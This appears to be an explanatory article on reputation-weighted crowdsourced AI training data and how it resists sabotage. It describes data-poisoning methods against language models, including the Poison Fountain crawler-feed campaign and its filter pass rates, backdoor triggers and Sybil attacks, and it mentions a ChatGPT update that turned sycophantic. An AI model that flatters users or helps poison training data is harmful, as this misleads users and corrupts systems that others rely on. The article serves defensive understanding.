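# Weighting Crowdsourced AI Training Data by Contributor Reputation: Resistance to Sabotage and the Entrenchment of Established Contributors

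## What does it mean to weight training data by reputation?

Many AI systems learn from material that outsiders supply, such as labels on pictures, votes between two answers, forum posts, thumbs-up clicks, or updates that a phone computes from its owner's typing. Reputation weighting gives more influence to contributors with a good record and less to those with a bad record or none. The system's operator first computes a *reputation score*, which summarises a contributor's past record or the trust that others place in that contributor. The operator then uses the score to derive a *weight*, which sets how much one contribution counts relative to the others in training or in a vote.

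Weighting training data by reputation is meant to protect the model from data submitted by careless or hostile contributors. It also gives little influence to people who have no record yet, even when they are right.

### Systems that learn from a crowd

Labels are the oldest kind of crowdsourced training data. Researchers building ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs that shaped image recognition in the 2010s, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace to confirm what the pictures showed.

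*Preference data* are human judgements of which of two AI answers is better. Developers use them to train models to give the kind of answers people choose. On Chatbot Arena, a public website that researchers at Berkeley opened in 2023, anyone can type a question, read two answers from unnamed models and vote. Its operators have released batches of these votes for others to train on.

Written examples reach models in far larger amounts. Google has a deal worth US$60 million a year to train its models on conversations from the forum site Reddit, according to Exame's *Ele criou um fórum no Reddit para sabotar o negócio bilionário* (2026).

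A rating can also be used directly as a reward, a number that the model is trained to increase. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT to the reward for an update of its GPT-4o model. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering, and it named the clicks as one likely cause.

In *federated learning*, participants keep their data and send only model updates to a server, which combines them. Google trains word prediction for its Gboard phone keyboard this way. A "contributor" may be a paid worker, an anonymous voter, a forum account, a phone or, when a company copies text from the open web, a whole website.

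### Carelessness, honest error and sabotage

A careless paid worker who clicks through a hundred pictures without looking makes random mistakes, so a few careful workers labelling the same pictures will usually outvote that worker.

Honest errors are harder to average away, because people often make the same ones. If most volunteers confuse two similar mushrooms, asking more volunteers produces more of the same wrong label. Similarly, a laboratory's faulty method affects everything the laboratory submits. Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *ANML*, treat this as the realistic case for scientific data. The ChatGPT users who rewarded flattery are another example, since they clicked on replies they liked and need not have meant any harm.

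*Data poisoning* is a form of sabotage in which someone supplies training data meant to damage or steer the model that learns from it. The saboteur chooses the error and can change it when a defence appears. Some poisoners see themselves as protesters, and Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026) compares them with hotel workers who put salt in the sugar bowls during a labour dispute. Others want sales, and Jacobs's *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts* describes sellers of peptides and hormone treatments who plant discussions on Reddit so that AI systems will repeat their brand names.

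A score based on past accuracy does not record contributors' motives. Careless workers, mistaken volunteers and saboteurs all lose points because someone judged their contributions to be wrong.

### Poison Fountain

In January 2026 an anonymous group began asking website owners to join a sabotage campaign called Poison Fountain. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the campaign's stated aim: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". It also repeats a claim by the technology site The Register, based on a single unnamed source, that the group's members work for major US AI companies.

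AI companies gather text with crawlers, programs that visit web pages and copy them. A website owner who joins the campaign sets their server to recognise crawlers and send them material from the project's feed, which generates new faulty prose or code for each request.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), by security researchers in Germany, is the most careful measurement of this output. The team collected 2,000 responses from the feed in August 2026, and three members checked a sample of 322 by hand. They found a false fact, an invented or misused programming function, or broken logic in 219 of them (68%). These defects are easy to miss. One response is an ordinary-sounding baseball report about the Fort Worth Astros, a team that does not exist. Another contains code that is valid in form but writes an empty value exactly when there is a real value to write.

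The team then ran the output through public curation pipelines, which are sequences of automatic filters that dataset builders use to clean scraped material. Of the poisoned code, 93.6% passed the pipeline built for the StarCoder2 dataset, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from the repository site GitHub. Less of the prose passed, with 50.8% getting through the filters of C4, 13.0% those of FineWeb and 0.1% those of DCLM-baseline, three well-known text collections. The filters did not catch the errors even in the prose they removed. Most removals came from a single rule about how many words contain a letter, and that rule rejects genuine technical documentation even more often.

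Nobody outside the companies knows how much of this has reached a commercial model, because the companies do not publish what their crawlers fetch or what they keep. Common Crawl, a public web archive from which many training sets derive, stored 14 documents from the feed between January and June 2026. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the material, so their study does not show what effect it would have.

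Related experiments make harm plausible. Other researchers planted a hidden trigger in language models with only 250 documents, though those documents all taught the same trigger, whereas Poison Fountain spreads unrelated errors. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that injected web text contaminated base models, which have only been trained on raw text, at every size tested. Further training on example answers weakened the effect, especially in larger models.

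Newspapers and trade sites covered the wider movement in August 2026. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing effort to make future models less useful. Exame counted 34,000 members in r/PoisonAI, a Reddit group founded in January, while AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported 46,000 followers. The favourite story was that DuckDuckGo's AI search summary had said President Trump had died of rabies. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*, DuckDuckGo fixed the result and said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the tool.

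The rabies episode shows that people will coordinate to deceive AI systems, but it does not show that they have damaged a trained model. The search tool had fetched fabricated pages and summarised them, as the security specialist Teddy Ferdinand explains in Exame's report, and the model behind it may have been working correctly.

For anyone defending a training set, the pipeline results matter more than the headline findings because they show that filters that check form miss well-written errors. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend checking either whether the content is correct or where it came from. Reputation weighting is a check on origin. It has a gap in this case, because a website that has been honest for ten years could start forwarding crawlers to the feed while its score still reflected those ten years.

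### Three ways to apply a weight

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, its parameters, so as to lower a *loss*, which measures how far the model's output lies from a contributed example. Ordinary training adds up the losses of all examples and treats them alike. Weighted training lowers this sum instead:

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, (xᵢ, yᵢ) is the i-th example (such as a picture and its label), ℓ is the loss on that example, and wᵢ is its weight. Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary training. Only the ratios between weights affect where the minimum lies, since doubling every weight doubles L without moving its lowest point.

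The direct method is to multiply each example's loss by its weight, as in the formula. At each training step, an example with weight 0.9 then contributes a gradient three times as large as it would with weight 0.3.

An operator can also change how often each example is drawn, leaving the loss unchanged. Under the rule given by Zahn and colleagues, the operator draws example i with probability wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ. Over many draws, the average gradient has the same direction as under the scaled loss. In a short run the two methods can give different results, because a low-weight example is drawn rarely or never, and has its full effect when it is.

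*Gating* is the all-or-nothing form of weighting, which counts contributors above a score threshold fully and excludes the rest. Dataset builders have, for instance, admitted web pages according to the karma, or net votes, of the Reddit posts that linked to them. Zahn and colleagues use a similar method in their experiments, training on only the 70% of samples with the highest combined weight, because complete exclusion defends more strongly than a reduced weight. Exclusion also discards any correct data in the remaining 30%.

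In federated learning, the server receives model updates and never sees the examples, so the weights apply to the updates instead. The standard method weights each update by the amount of data behind it. *Auction-Based Ex-Post-Payment Incentive Mechanism Design for Horizontal Federated Learning* (2022) objects that participants are likely to lie about that amount. *Efficient Core-selecting Incentive Mechanism for Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (2023) proposes weighting each participant's model by their share of the total reputation.

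### Ten votes

Majority voting gives each of m people the same weight, 1/m. *When Crowdsourcing Meets Mobile Sensing* (2015) describes a common alternative that sets each person's weight in proportion to their accuracy on training questions. *Perceptions and Truth* (2013) suggests using reputations computed earlier to give more reputable users more influence.

Suppose ten people compare two AI answers, A and B, and the winner becomes a training example of a good answer. Six are *newcomers*, contributors with little or no record in the system, and each has weight 0.3. The other four are *established contributors*, whose records have earned them a high weight, here 0.9 each. The newcomers all choose A, and the established contributors all choose B.

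| Rule | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 6 | 4 | A |
| Votes weighted by reputation | 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 | 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 | B |
| Gate at a score of 0.5 | 0 | 4 | B |

Weighting by reputation protects the model if the six are saboteurs, but if they are right, it trains the model to give the worse answer and discards their correction. The arithmetic is identical in both cases, so the weights can't be used to tell them apart.

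These weights are plausible, since Zahn and colleagues propose reputation values of 0.30 to 0.50 for a new contributor and 0.70 to 0.90 for an established one with a good record. They multiply reputation by three other factors to get the final weight, so the example shows only one part of their method. They use the low starting value to address the *cold start* problem, which is how to score a contributor about whom there is no evidence yet. Contributors with a history of low-quality work receive 0.10 to 0.30, so the lowest value for a new contributor equals the highest value for one with a poor record.

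With equal votes, five newcomers can outvote the four established contributors. With the weights above, it takes thirteen, because twelve would only tie at 3.6. Lowering the newcomers' weight further raises that number, equally for saboteurs and for honest people who have spotted a mistake. Reputation weighting therefore involves a trade-off, because making it harder for unknown attackers to win a vote also makes it harder for unknown experts.

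Whether the sabotage that weighting prevents matters more than the corrections it blocks depends on how often the newcomers are saboteurs. Suppose that, across many disputes like this one, the newcomers are saboteurs in a share q and right in the rest. Weighted voting then errs in a share 1 − q of the disputes, and equal voting errs in a share q. If a successful sabotage does c times the damage of a lost correction, weighting is the better rule when q is greater than 1/(1 + c). With equal damage, more than half of the disputes would have to be attacks. If sabotage is nine times as harmful, more than one in ten is enough. Poison Fountain shows that saboteurs exist, but not how large q is in any particular crowd.

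Human moderators face the same choice but have no formula for making it. Jacobs quotes a Reddit moderator who, while looking for planted posts, worried about becoming "punitive to the people who aren't doing this maliciously".

### Accounts, identities and later votes

So far, each vote has come from a different person. In a *Sybil attack*, one person runs many accounts to gain influence, so the thirteen newcomers needed above might be one person with thirteen email addresses. *Whitewashing* means dropping an account with a bad record and starting again under a new name. This benefits the contributor whenever a newcomer's weight exceeds that of someone with a bad record, which is a reason to keep the starting weight low. An operator can exempt some honest newcomers from the low starting weight by making them *pretrusted contributors*, people trusted from the start on outside evidence such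 as a verified identity.

In *consensus-based scoring*, the result of a vote also changes contributors' scores, which rise for those who agreed with the group's final result and fall for those who disagreed. Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking feature of the social network X, works partly this way. *Reshaping Mobile Crowd Sensing using Cross Validation to Improve Data Credibility* (2017) describes a close variant for data gathered by phone, in which a rater gains reputation if the rating points the same way as the change in the shared estimate and loses it otherwise.

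A simple version adds 0.05 to each score on the winning side, subtracts 0.05 from each on the losing side, and uses the score as the weight. Applied to the ten votes, it raises the established contributors to 0.95 and lowers the newcomers to 0.25. Outvoting the same four people now takes sixteen newcomers instead of thirteen, even if the original six were right. Over many votes, such a rule can produce *entrenchment*, influence that persists because of past standing and no longer reflects present quality.

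## How is a reputation score computed and turned into a weight?

A score that rises or falls by 0.05 after every vote is crude because it does not estimate anything. Better methods estimate a specific quantity, usually the chance that a contributor's next answer will be right. They differ mainly in the evidence they use. An operator can check contributors' answers against known ones, compare contributors with one another, or ask them whom they trust. A federated learning server can instead compare model updates and give lower scores to those that differ most from the rest.

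### Test questions with known answers

The operator scores contributors only on gold questions, which are questions whose answers it already knows. It mixes these in with ordinary questions, and contributors cannot tell the two apart.

The plain share of right answers is a poor score for a short record, since one right answer out of one would give a perfect 100%. The usual remedy is to start from a *prior*, a distribution that describes how accurate a contributor might be before any answers come in. With a Beta(a, b) prior, r right answers and w wrong ones turn the distribution into Beta(a + r, b + w), which has the mean (a + r) / (a + b + r + w). Setting a and b to 1 treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely at the outset, and the estimate becomes:

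estimated accuracy = (1 + right answers) / (2 + answers checked)

In effect, every contributor starts with one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, so a newcomer scores 0.50. A first right answer raises the score to 0.67, and a first wrong answer lowers it to 0.33. Nine right out of ten gives 0.83, while ninety out of a hundred gives 0.89, so the longer record scores higher at the same accuracy.

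A larger prior keeps a newcomer's score near its starting value for longer. Under Beta(10, 10) a newcomer also starts at 0.50, but ten right answers in a row raise the score only to 0.67, compared with 0.92 under Beta(1, 1).

Someone has to supply the answers to gold questions, and contributors who agree with that person score higher. This hardly matters when the question is whether a photograph shows a cat, but it matters more for preference data, where the "known" answer may be a matter of taste. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train on preference data, lists agreement with the designers' own gold labels as one possible check on annotators. It also raises the question of whether annotators who give too many unexpected answers should be removed from the pool. According to the paper, developers settle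 such matters in very different ways and often give only partial reasons or none. Passing such a test shows that an annotator shares the designers' judgement, which may not be the judgement the model should learn.

### Agreement with other contributors

Often nobody has the right answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) considers this problem in patient records, which contain errors even though the patient's true answer may never be available. The problem is circular because working out each observer's accuracy depends on knowing the right answers, and working out the most probable answers depends on knowing how accurate the observers are.

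Their solution, *expectation-maximisation* (EM), starts from a guess and improves the two sets of estimates in turn:

1. Guess the right answers. The majority vote is the usual starting point, as *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) notes.
2. Estimate each person's accuracy as the share of their answers that match the current guess, counting each match by its probability (the maximisation step).
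3. Use these accuracies to recompute the probability of each possible answer (the expectation step).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the accuracies barely change or, as in the version set out in *SkillAggregation* (2024), until the procedure reaches a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each judge whether the mushrooms in ten pictures are edible. For simplicity, assume that edible and poisonous mushrooms are equally common and that each person is equally accurate on both. The table shows the estimated chance that the majority is right about each picture.

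| Pictures | Who disagrees | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Nobody | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| 5–6 | Ben alone | 100% | 84% | 82% |
| 7–9 | Cal alone | 100% | 94% | 94% |
| 10 | Ana alone | 100% | 51% | 39% |

In round 1, Ana matches the majority on nine pictures, Ben on eight and Cal on seven, so their estimated accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. On picture 10, either Ben and Cal are right and Ana is wrong, or Ana is right and they are both wrong. The chance of seeing these three answers is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 in the first case and 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 in the second. The majority's chance of being right is therefore 0.056 / (0.056 + 0.054), or 51%.

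Round 2 recomputes the accuracies with these probabilities in place of certainties. Ana's expected number of right answers is 4 × 0.988 + 2 × 0.84 + 3 × 0.939 + 0.491 = 8.94, which gives her an accuracy of 0.894. Ben's accuracy falls to 0.760 and Cal's to 0.632. For picture 10, the product is now 0.051 for the majority's answer and 0.079 for Ana's, so the probability that the majority is right drops to 39% and Ana's answer becomes the more probable one.

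After two rounds, the method has overturned a two-to-one vote without using any gold questions. However, Ana's influence on picture 10 comes entirely from having agreed with the majority on the other nine. If all three contributors had learned their mushrooms from the same faulty field guide, they would agree on its mistakes and receive high scores for them. The model behind the method excludes this case by assuming that, given the true answer, contributors make errors independently of one another.

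The starting guess also matters because the model would fit the table equally well if every edible mushroom were relabeled poisonous, every poisonous one edible, and each accuracy p changed to 1 − p. Starting from the majority vote selects the solution in which most people are usually right. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) describes a firmer starting point. It treated two AI classifiers as the contributors and used 400 human gold labels to make the initial estimates of how often each one erred. Gold questions can thus be combined with agreement, so that a few hundred expensive answers guide how the method treats many cheap ones.

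Dawid and Skene's full model replaces the single accuracy with a *confusion matrix*, a table for each contributor that gives the chance of each answer for each possible truth. The probability that the truth is t is then proportional to

π(t) × C₁(t, y₁) × C₂(t, y₂) × …

where π(t) is how common t is overall and Cⱼ(t, yⱼ) is the chance that contributor j gives the answer yⱼ when the truth is t. This makes use of one-sided errors. Take a cautious forager who calls 60% of edible mushrooms edible but only 1% of poisonous ones. When this person answers "edible", the odds that the mushroom is edible rise sixtyfold. The answer "poisonous" raises the odds of poison only about two and a half times.

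The method needs contributors who answer some of the same questions, and it favours people who have given many answers and who share the prevailing view. Someone who has answered only one question, and disagreed with the prevailing answer, may get an estimated accuracy near zero unless the operator adds a prior.

### Reliability scores for preference data

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that the standard model of preference data assumes all annotators share a single preference mechanism. A common refinement gives annotator j a reliability βⱼ, so that the chance of choosing answer A over answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−βⱼ(r_A − r_B))), where r_A and r_B are the hidden qualities of the two answers. An annotator with β = 0 chooses at random. If A is better by one unit, an annotator with β = 2 picks it 88% of the time. The refined model still assumes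 one scale of quality for everyone, and annotators differ only in how closely they follow it.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, similarly assume, and say explicitly, that each comparison has a hidden "true preference". They treat it as a statistical summary of conflicting judgements and do not mean to force a single correct answer. They run Dawid and Skene's method on votes for A, for B or for a tie, and define an annotator's reliability as the chance that their vote matches the inferred preference, averaged across these three cases. The most probable preference becomes the training label, unless it is a tie, in which case they drop the comparison.

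They then weight each remaining comparison by how strongly its reliable annotators agree. They add up the reliabilities of the annotators who chose A and of those who chose B, convert the two sums to shares, and compute the entropy H of the split, which is 0 when all agree and 1 when the shares are equal. With s = 1 − H, the comparison's weight in the loss is ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1). At the default setting λ = 1, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88, an evenly split one gets 0.50, and a three-to-two vote among equally reliable annotators gets 0.51. An annotator's reliability therefore helps determine both the label and its weight, but the weight applies to the comparison, not to the annotator.

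Huang and colleagues tested this on two small open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using three training methods and two datasets. They used the benchmarks AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. Of the 36 scores they report, 32 rose with reliability weighting and four fell, and 15 of the gains were statistically significant. When the Llama model was trained on the MultiPref dataset with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, weighting raised its Arena-Hard win rate from 43.7% to 46.6%. The gains were larger where ordinary training had failed. In one such case, the Llama model scored 6.1% on Arena-Hard after ordinary training and 26.1% with reliability weighting, still below the 36.9% it had scored before this training.

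Most of the improvement came from estimating reliability. Removing that step from the DPO run while keeping the agreement weights lowered the Arena-Hard score to 42.5%, slightly below ordinary training. Removing the agreement weights while keeping the estimates gave 45.4%.

The reason the estimates helped is less clear. The method classified 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under equal voting, so it trained on fewer disputed cases. A simpler filter, which removed annotations whose annotators had reported low confidence, reached 45.2%. But it removed only about 4% of annotations, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of better labels from the benefit of discarding more disagreement. The second dataset, HelpSteer2, has no annotator identities, so Huang and colleagues used each annotation's position in the list as a stand-in. A reliability score there may therefore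 describe a mixture of people.

Most of MultiPref's 227 annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8. A few scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labelled too little for a stable estimate. Their low scores reflect missing evidence more than bad work, but the weight formula treats both the same way.

The assumption of one true preference is also a problem when people want different things. One of the paper's low-agreement examples is a request for ways to keep food warm. If two thirds of annotators prefer a short reply and one third prefer a thorough one, both groups may be reporting their preferences accurately, but the method would still tend to rate the smaller group as less reliable. The benchmarks could not reveal the loss, because their judge does not measure what the minority wanted.

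### Penalties for disagreement

Dawid and Skene's model describes people who make random errors. A saboteur may, for example, answer "yes" to everything or attack only selected tasks. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, in *Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing* (2014), designed scores that make no assumption about how hostile workers behave. The operator penalises workers when their labels conflict with other workers' labels, removes those with the highest penalties, and passes the remaining labels to a standard method such as majority voting or EM.

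The simpler version, the *soft penalty*, uses only contested tasks. If d people gave the same answer to a task, each receives a penalty of 1/d, so a worker who gave an answer alone receives 1 and a worker who was one of ten receives 0.1. A worker's overall penalty is the average across the contested tasks they labelled. In the mushroom example, pictures 5 to 10 are contested. Ana is alone in her answer once and shares it with one other worker five times, so her penalty is (1 + 5 × 0.5) / 6 = 0.58. Ben's is 0.67 and Cal's is 0.75, which gives the same ranking as EM.

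A group of saboteurs can manipulate this by choosing the same tasks and leaving an honest worker isolated. The *hard penalty* limits such targeting. For each contested task, the operator penalises one person from each side, choosing them so that the penalties are spread as evenly as possible over the whole workforce. A worker's score is the number of penalties they receive. Anyone involved in very many disputes will still get a high score, so the rule works against prolific troublemakers, but it does little to separate workers with similar numbers of disputes. In the ten-picture example, Ana, Ben and Cal get four penalties each.

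The hard penalty is unusual in favouring people with short records, since someone who has labelled three tasks can collect at most three penalties. This protects honest newcomers, but also a saboteur who spreads the work over many small accounts.

Jagabathula and colleagues prove that the soft penalty ranks workers correctly by reliability when no one is hostile, every task goes to a large number of workers, and the work is divided evenly. They also prove a result for the case where hostile workers answer "yes" to everything and half the true answers are "yes". In that case, an honest worker who is always right receives a lower penalty than the hostile workers only if the honest share of the workforce exceeds 1 / (1 + μ), where μ is twice the honest workers' average accuracy, minus one. If honest workers are right 80% of the time on average, μ is 0.6 and they must make up more than 62.5%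 of the workforce.

Their third theorem sets a limit on all methods of this type. If k saboteurs know every honest answer, they can target any group of tasks that at most k honest workers labelled between them. Each saboteur can label the same tasks as one of those workers and give the opposite answers. The labels then look the same whichever side is honest, so a rule that uses labels alone can't tell the sides apart, and for some set of true answers it will get at least half of those tasks wrong. This holds even if the honest workers make no mistakes. If hard penalties also decide the labels, k saboteurs can spoil no more tasks than the even spread assigns to the 2k most heavily loaded honest workers.

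The team then tried both penalties on five real sets of crowdsourced labels, removing up to ten workers from each. These are the average accuracies:

| How the labels were combined | No removal | Soft penalty | Hard penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.0% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| EM | 81.6% | 81.7% | 84.7% |
| KOS, another algorithm for weighting workers | 62.1% | 73.2% | 79.9% |

These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit. For each dataset, the table uses the number of removals that gave the best accuracy, which an operator can't identify without already having the true answers. The average gain for EM also comes almost entirely from one dataset on document relevance, where accuracy rose from 64.7% to 78.9%. On the other four, it rose by at most 0.6 percentage points.

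Removing workers can even do harm. In a simulation with 100 workers, about 30 of them hostile, Jagabathula and colleagues removed the 15 with the highest penalties. When the hostile workers always gave the wrong answer and labelled many tasks, this increased EM's errors by 49%. EM had estimated that these workers were reliably wrong and was reversing their answers, so removing them discarded useful information.

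### Vouching

Given the third theorem, an operator's only option is to use evidence from outside the labels. Vouching systems do this by starting with a few pretrusted people and extending trust from them to others.

The best-known example comes from file sharing. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003), wanted to stop users of peer-to-peer networks from downloading fake files. Each peer i rates every other peer j by subtracting bad downloads from good ones, and sets negative results to zero. Dividing these ratings by their sum gives shares cᵢⱼ that add up to 1, so nobody gains influence by handing out huge ratings. A peer's global trust is then the sum of the shares it receives, each multiplied by the trust of the peer giving it:

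tⱼ ← (1 − a) × Σᵢ cᵢⱼ tᵢ + a × pⱼ

The term pⱼ is positive only for pretrusted peers, and the constant a sets how much trust returns to them in each round. Without this return, saboteurs who praised only one another could trap trust among themselves. In the team's simulations of 1,000 peers, the values settled in fewer than ten rounds.

Newcomers start with a trust of zero. Kamvar and colleagues chose this to make whitewashing unprofitable, but as a result an unknown peer and a known cheat can have the same score. They also found that trust can reinforce itself. In a simulated network of 20 honest peers where everyone downloaded from the most trusted source available, one peer came to supply almost every file it could offer, although it was no more honest than the others. Choosing sources at random in proportion to trust removed most of the imbalance. The team also reserved a 10% chance of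 selection for peers with zero trust, because newcomers might otherwise never be able to earn any.

EigenTrust does not limit how much influence a single peer can accumulate. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2024), in *Solidago*, address this with LipschiTrust, an algorithm that caps each user's trust at 1. It runs on Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos to decide which ones deserve recommendation. Tournesol pretrusts people with an email address from a domain that does not hand out accounts freely. An address at the World Health Organization would qualify, and one from a free provider would not. Others gain trust when existing users vouch for them, by the rule

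Tᵥ ← min{ 1, preᵥ + 0.8 × Σᵤ Tᵤ / (5 + nᵤ) }

Here preᵥ is 1 for a pretrusted user and 0 for anyone else. The sum runs over the users u who vouch for v, and nᵤ is the number of people u vouches for. The factor 0.8 makes trust decay with each step away from the pretrusted users. The 5 acts like five extra vouches that go to nobody, so when a user vouches for a second person, the first person's share falls only from 1/6 to 1/7, instead of halving as it would under an even split.

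In an example with four people, Dora is pretrusted and vouches for Emil and Fay, Emil vouches for Dora and Fay, Fay vouches for nobody, and Gus vouches for Fay.

| Person | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Emil | 0 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Fay | 0 | 0.114 | 0.127 |
| Gus | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In round 1, Emil and Fay each receive 0.8 × 1/7 = 0.114 from Dora. In round 2, Emil passes on some of the trust he received, which adds 0.013 to Fay's score. Dora would gain the same amount, but her score is capped at 1. The values then stop changing. Gus stays at zero however many people he vouches for, because no chain of vouches leads to him from Dora.

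Hoang and colleagues prove that deleting all of one user's vouches changes trust scores by a total, across all users, of at most 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 4 times that user's own trust. Emil's vouches can therefore change trust by at most 0.46 in total, and here they change it by 0.013. If he also vouched for a hundred fake accounts, together they would receive less than 0.09 from him. The fakes could raise this total by vouching for one another, but not above the bound. No user's trust exceeds 1, so no user's vouches can change trust by more than 4 in total.

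This security relies on social ties and doesn't involve checking anyone's accuracy. An expert whom no trusted user knows has the same score as Gus, although Solidago, the larger system that contains LipschiTrust, still gives such people a small vote. Even a vouch from a fully trusted person who vouches for nobody else yields a score of only 0.13, and it takes eight such vouches to reach 1.

### From accuracy to weight

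Using the score itself as the weight, as in the ten-vote example, is simple but rarely optimal. For yes-or-no questions a better weight follows from the probabilities. Assume that both answers are equally likely beforehand, that contributor i is right with probability pᵢ whichever answer is true, and that contributors err independently. A "yes" from contributor i then multiplies the odds of "yes" by pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ), and a "no" divides them by the same amount. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) gives the general form of this product for Dawid and Skene's model and describes it as a weighted voting rule. Taking logarithms shows why, since the product becomes a sum:

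ln(odds of "yes") = Σ ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) over those who said "yes" − Σ ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) over those who said "no"

"Yes" is more likely to be correct exactly when the "yes" side has the larger total. The best weight for contributor i is therefore the *log-odds*, wᵢ = ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)). Under these assumptions, no other way of combining the votes is correct more often.

| Accuracy | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
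|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

One contributor who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, slightly more than the combined 2.03 of five contributors who are each right 60% of the time. If the one says "yes" and the five say "no", "yes" wins but has only a 54% chance of being correct, and a sixth contributor with 60% accuracy saying "no" would reverse the result. If weights were proportional to accuracy, the five would win by 3.0 to 0.9.

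A worker who is right only 40% of the time gets a negative weight, so their answer counts as evidence for the opposite one. EM used this evidence in the simulation where removing the hostile workers made the results worse.

Small errors in estimated accuracy change the weight a lot near the top of the scale. If an operator believes a contributor is right 99% of the time when the true figure is 90%, the contributor's weight more than doubles, and outvoting them takes twelve people with 60% accuracy instead of six. Dependence between voters also distorts the totals. If five people with 60% accuracy copy the same source, they supply one person's evidence, worth 0.41, but the formula gives them a combined weight of 2.03. The formula doesn't suit trust scores from vouching, because they aren't estimates of accuracy.

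Combining the log-odds weight with the Beta(1, 1) score from gold questions gives a simple rule:

weight = ln((1 + right answers) / (1 + wrong answers))

A newcomer with no record has an estimated accuracy of 50% and therefore a weight of ln(1/1) = 0, so a thousand such newcomers who all agreed would have no effect on the result. One correct answer to a gold question raises the weight to 0.69, and one wrong answer lowers it to −0.69. A negative weight makes the newcomer's next vote count against the answer they chose, unless the operator sets negative weights to zero.

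The newcomer's weight of zero comes entirely from the prior. An operator who has seen earlier newcomers get 70% of gold questions right could start the next one from a Beta(7, 3) prior. That newcomer would begin with a weight of 0.85, and three such newcomers who agreed would outvote the contributor who is right 90% of the time.

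## How much sabotage does reputation weighting stop?

Reputation weighting can stop most sabotage if the scores are accurate, but it can do worse than a method that ignores reputation if saboteurs obtain good scores. In one simulated attack with wrong labels, a model trained with equal weighting had an error rate of 29.1%. A weighting scheme cut this to 2.2% when the attackers had poor credentials. When many of them had faked good credentials, the error rate under the same scheme was 20.5%, more than twice that of a filter that ignored credentials.

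These figures come from Zahn and colleagues, who tested their method, ANML (Attribution-Native Machine Learning), on five public datasets.

### How ANML ranks training data

ANML gives each training sample four scores between 0 and 1 and, in its simplest version, multiplies them:

wᵢ = qᵢ × vᵢ × rᵢ × Tᵢ

Here r is the contributor's reputation. The verification score v depends on whether anyone has checked the data itself. It is 0.20 to 0.30 for data that only the contributor vouches for, 0.80 to 0.90 for peer-reviewed data, and up to 0.95 for data that an independent party has reproduced. T falls with age, halving about every 1.4 years for news and every 700 years for mathematics.

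The quality score q comes from Krum, a filter that other researchers published in 2017 for federated learning. Krum relies on honest participants sending similar updates. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others, where n is the number of participants and f is the number of attackers it should withstand. Suppose five phones send updates that, reduced to a single number, are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 5.0, and the operator allows for one attacker. Krum then compares each update with its two nearest neighbours. The updates 1.1 and 1.2 get a total of 0.02 each, while 5.0 gets 28.13, and Krum keeps the updates with the lowest totals. It would drop the fifth phone's update whether the owner was a saboteur or an honest participant whose update differed because nobody else was typing in Welsh.

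ANML applies this to single samples. It compares their gradients (the changes each sample would make to the model) and rescales the totals so that the most typical sample gets q = 1 and the most isolated gets q = 0.

Multiplying the scores lets one low value drag down the rest. A newcomer with r = 0.40 and unchecked data at v = 0.25 gets 0.10 from these two factors. An established contributor with r = 0.80 and peer-reviewed data at v = 0.85 gets 0.68, almost seven times as much. Multiplication also passes on any error in the scores, so Zahn and colleagues recommend a blend instead:

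wᵢ = 0.5 × softmax(q)ᵢ + 0.5 × softmax(v × r)ᵢ

The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the resulting shares add up to 1. Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, the largest share can be at most e (about 2.7) times the smallest. The blended values would barely restrain a saboteur if they were used directly as training weights. The experiments use them only to rank the samples for the 70% cut described earlier, so the results below measure a form of gating.

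### Results with and without an attack

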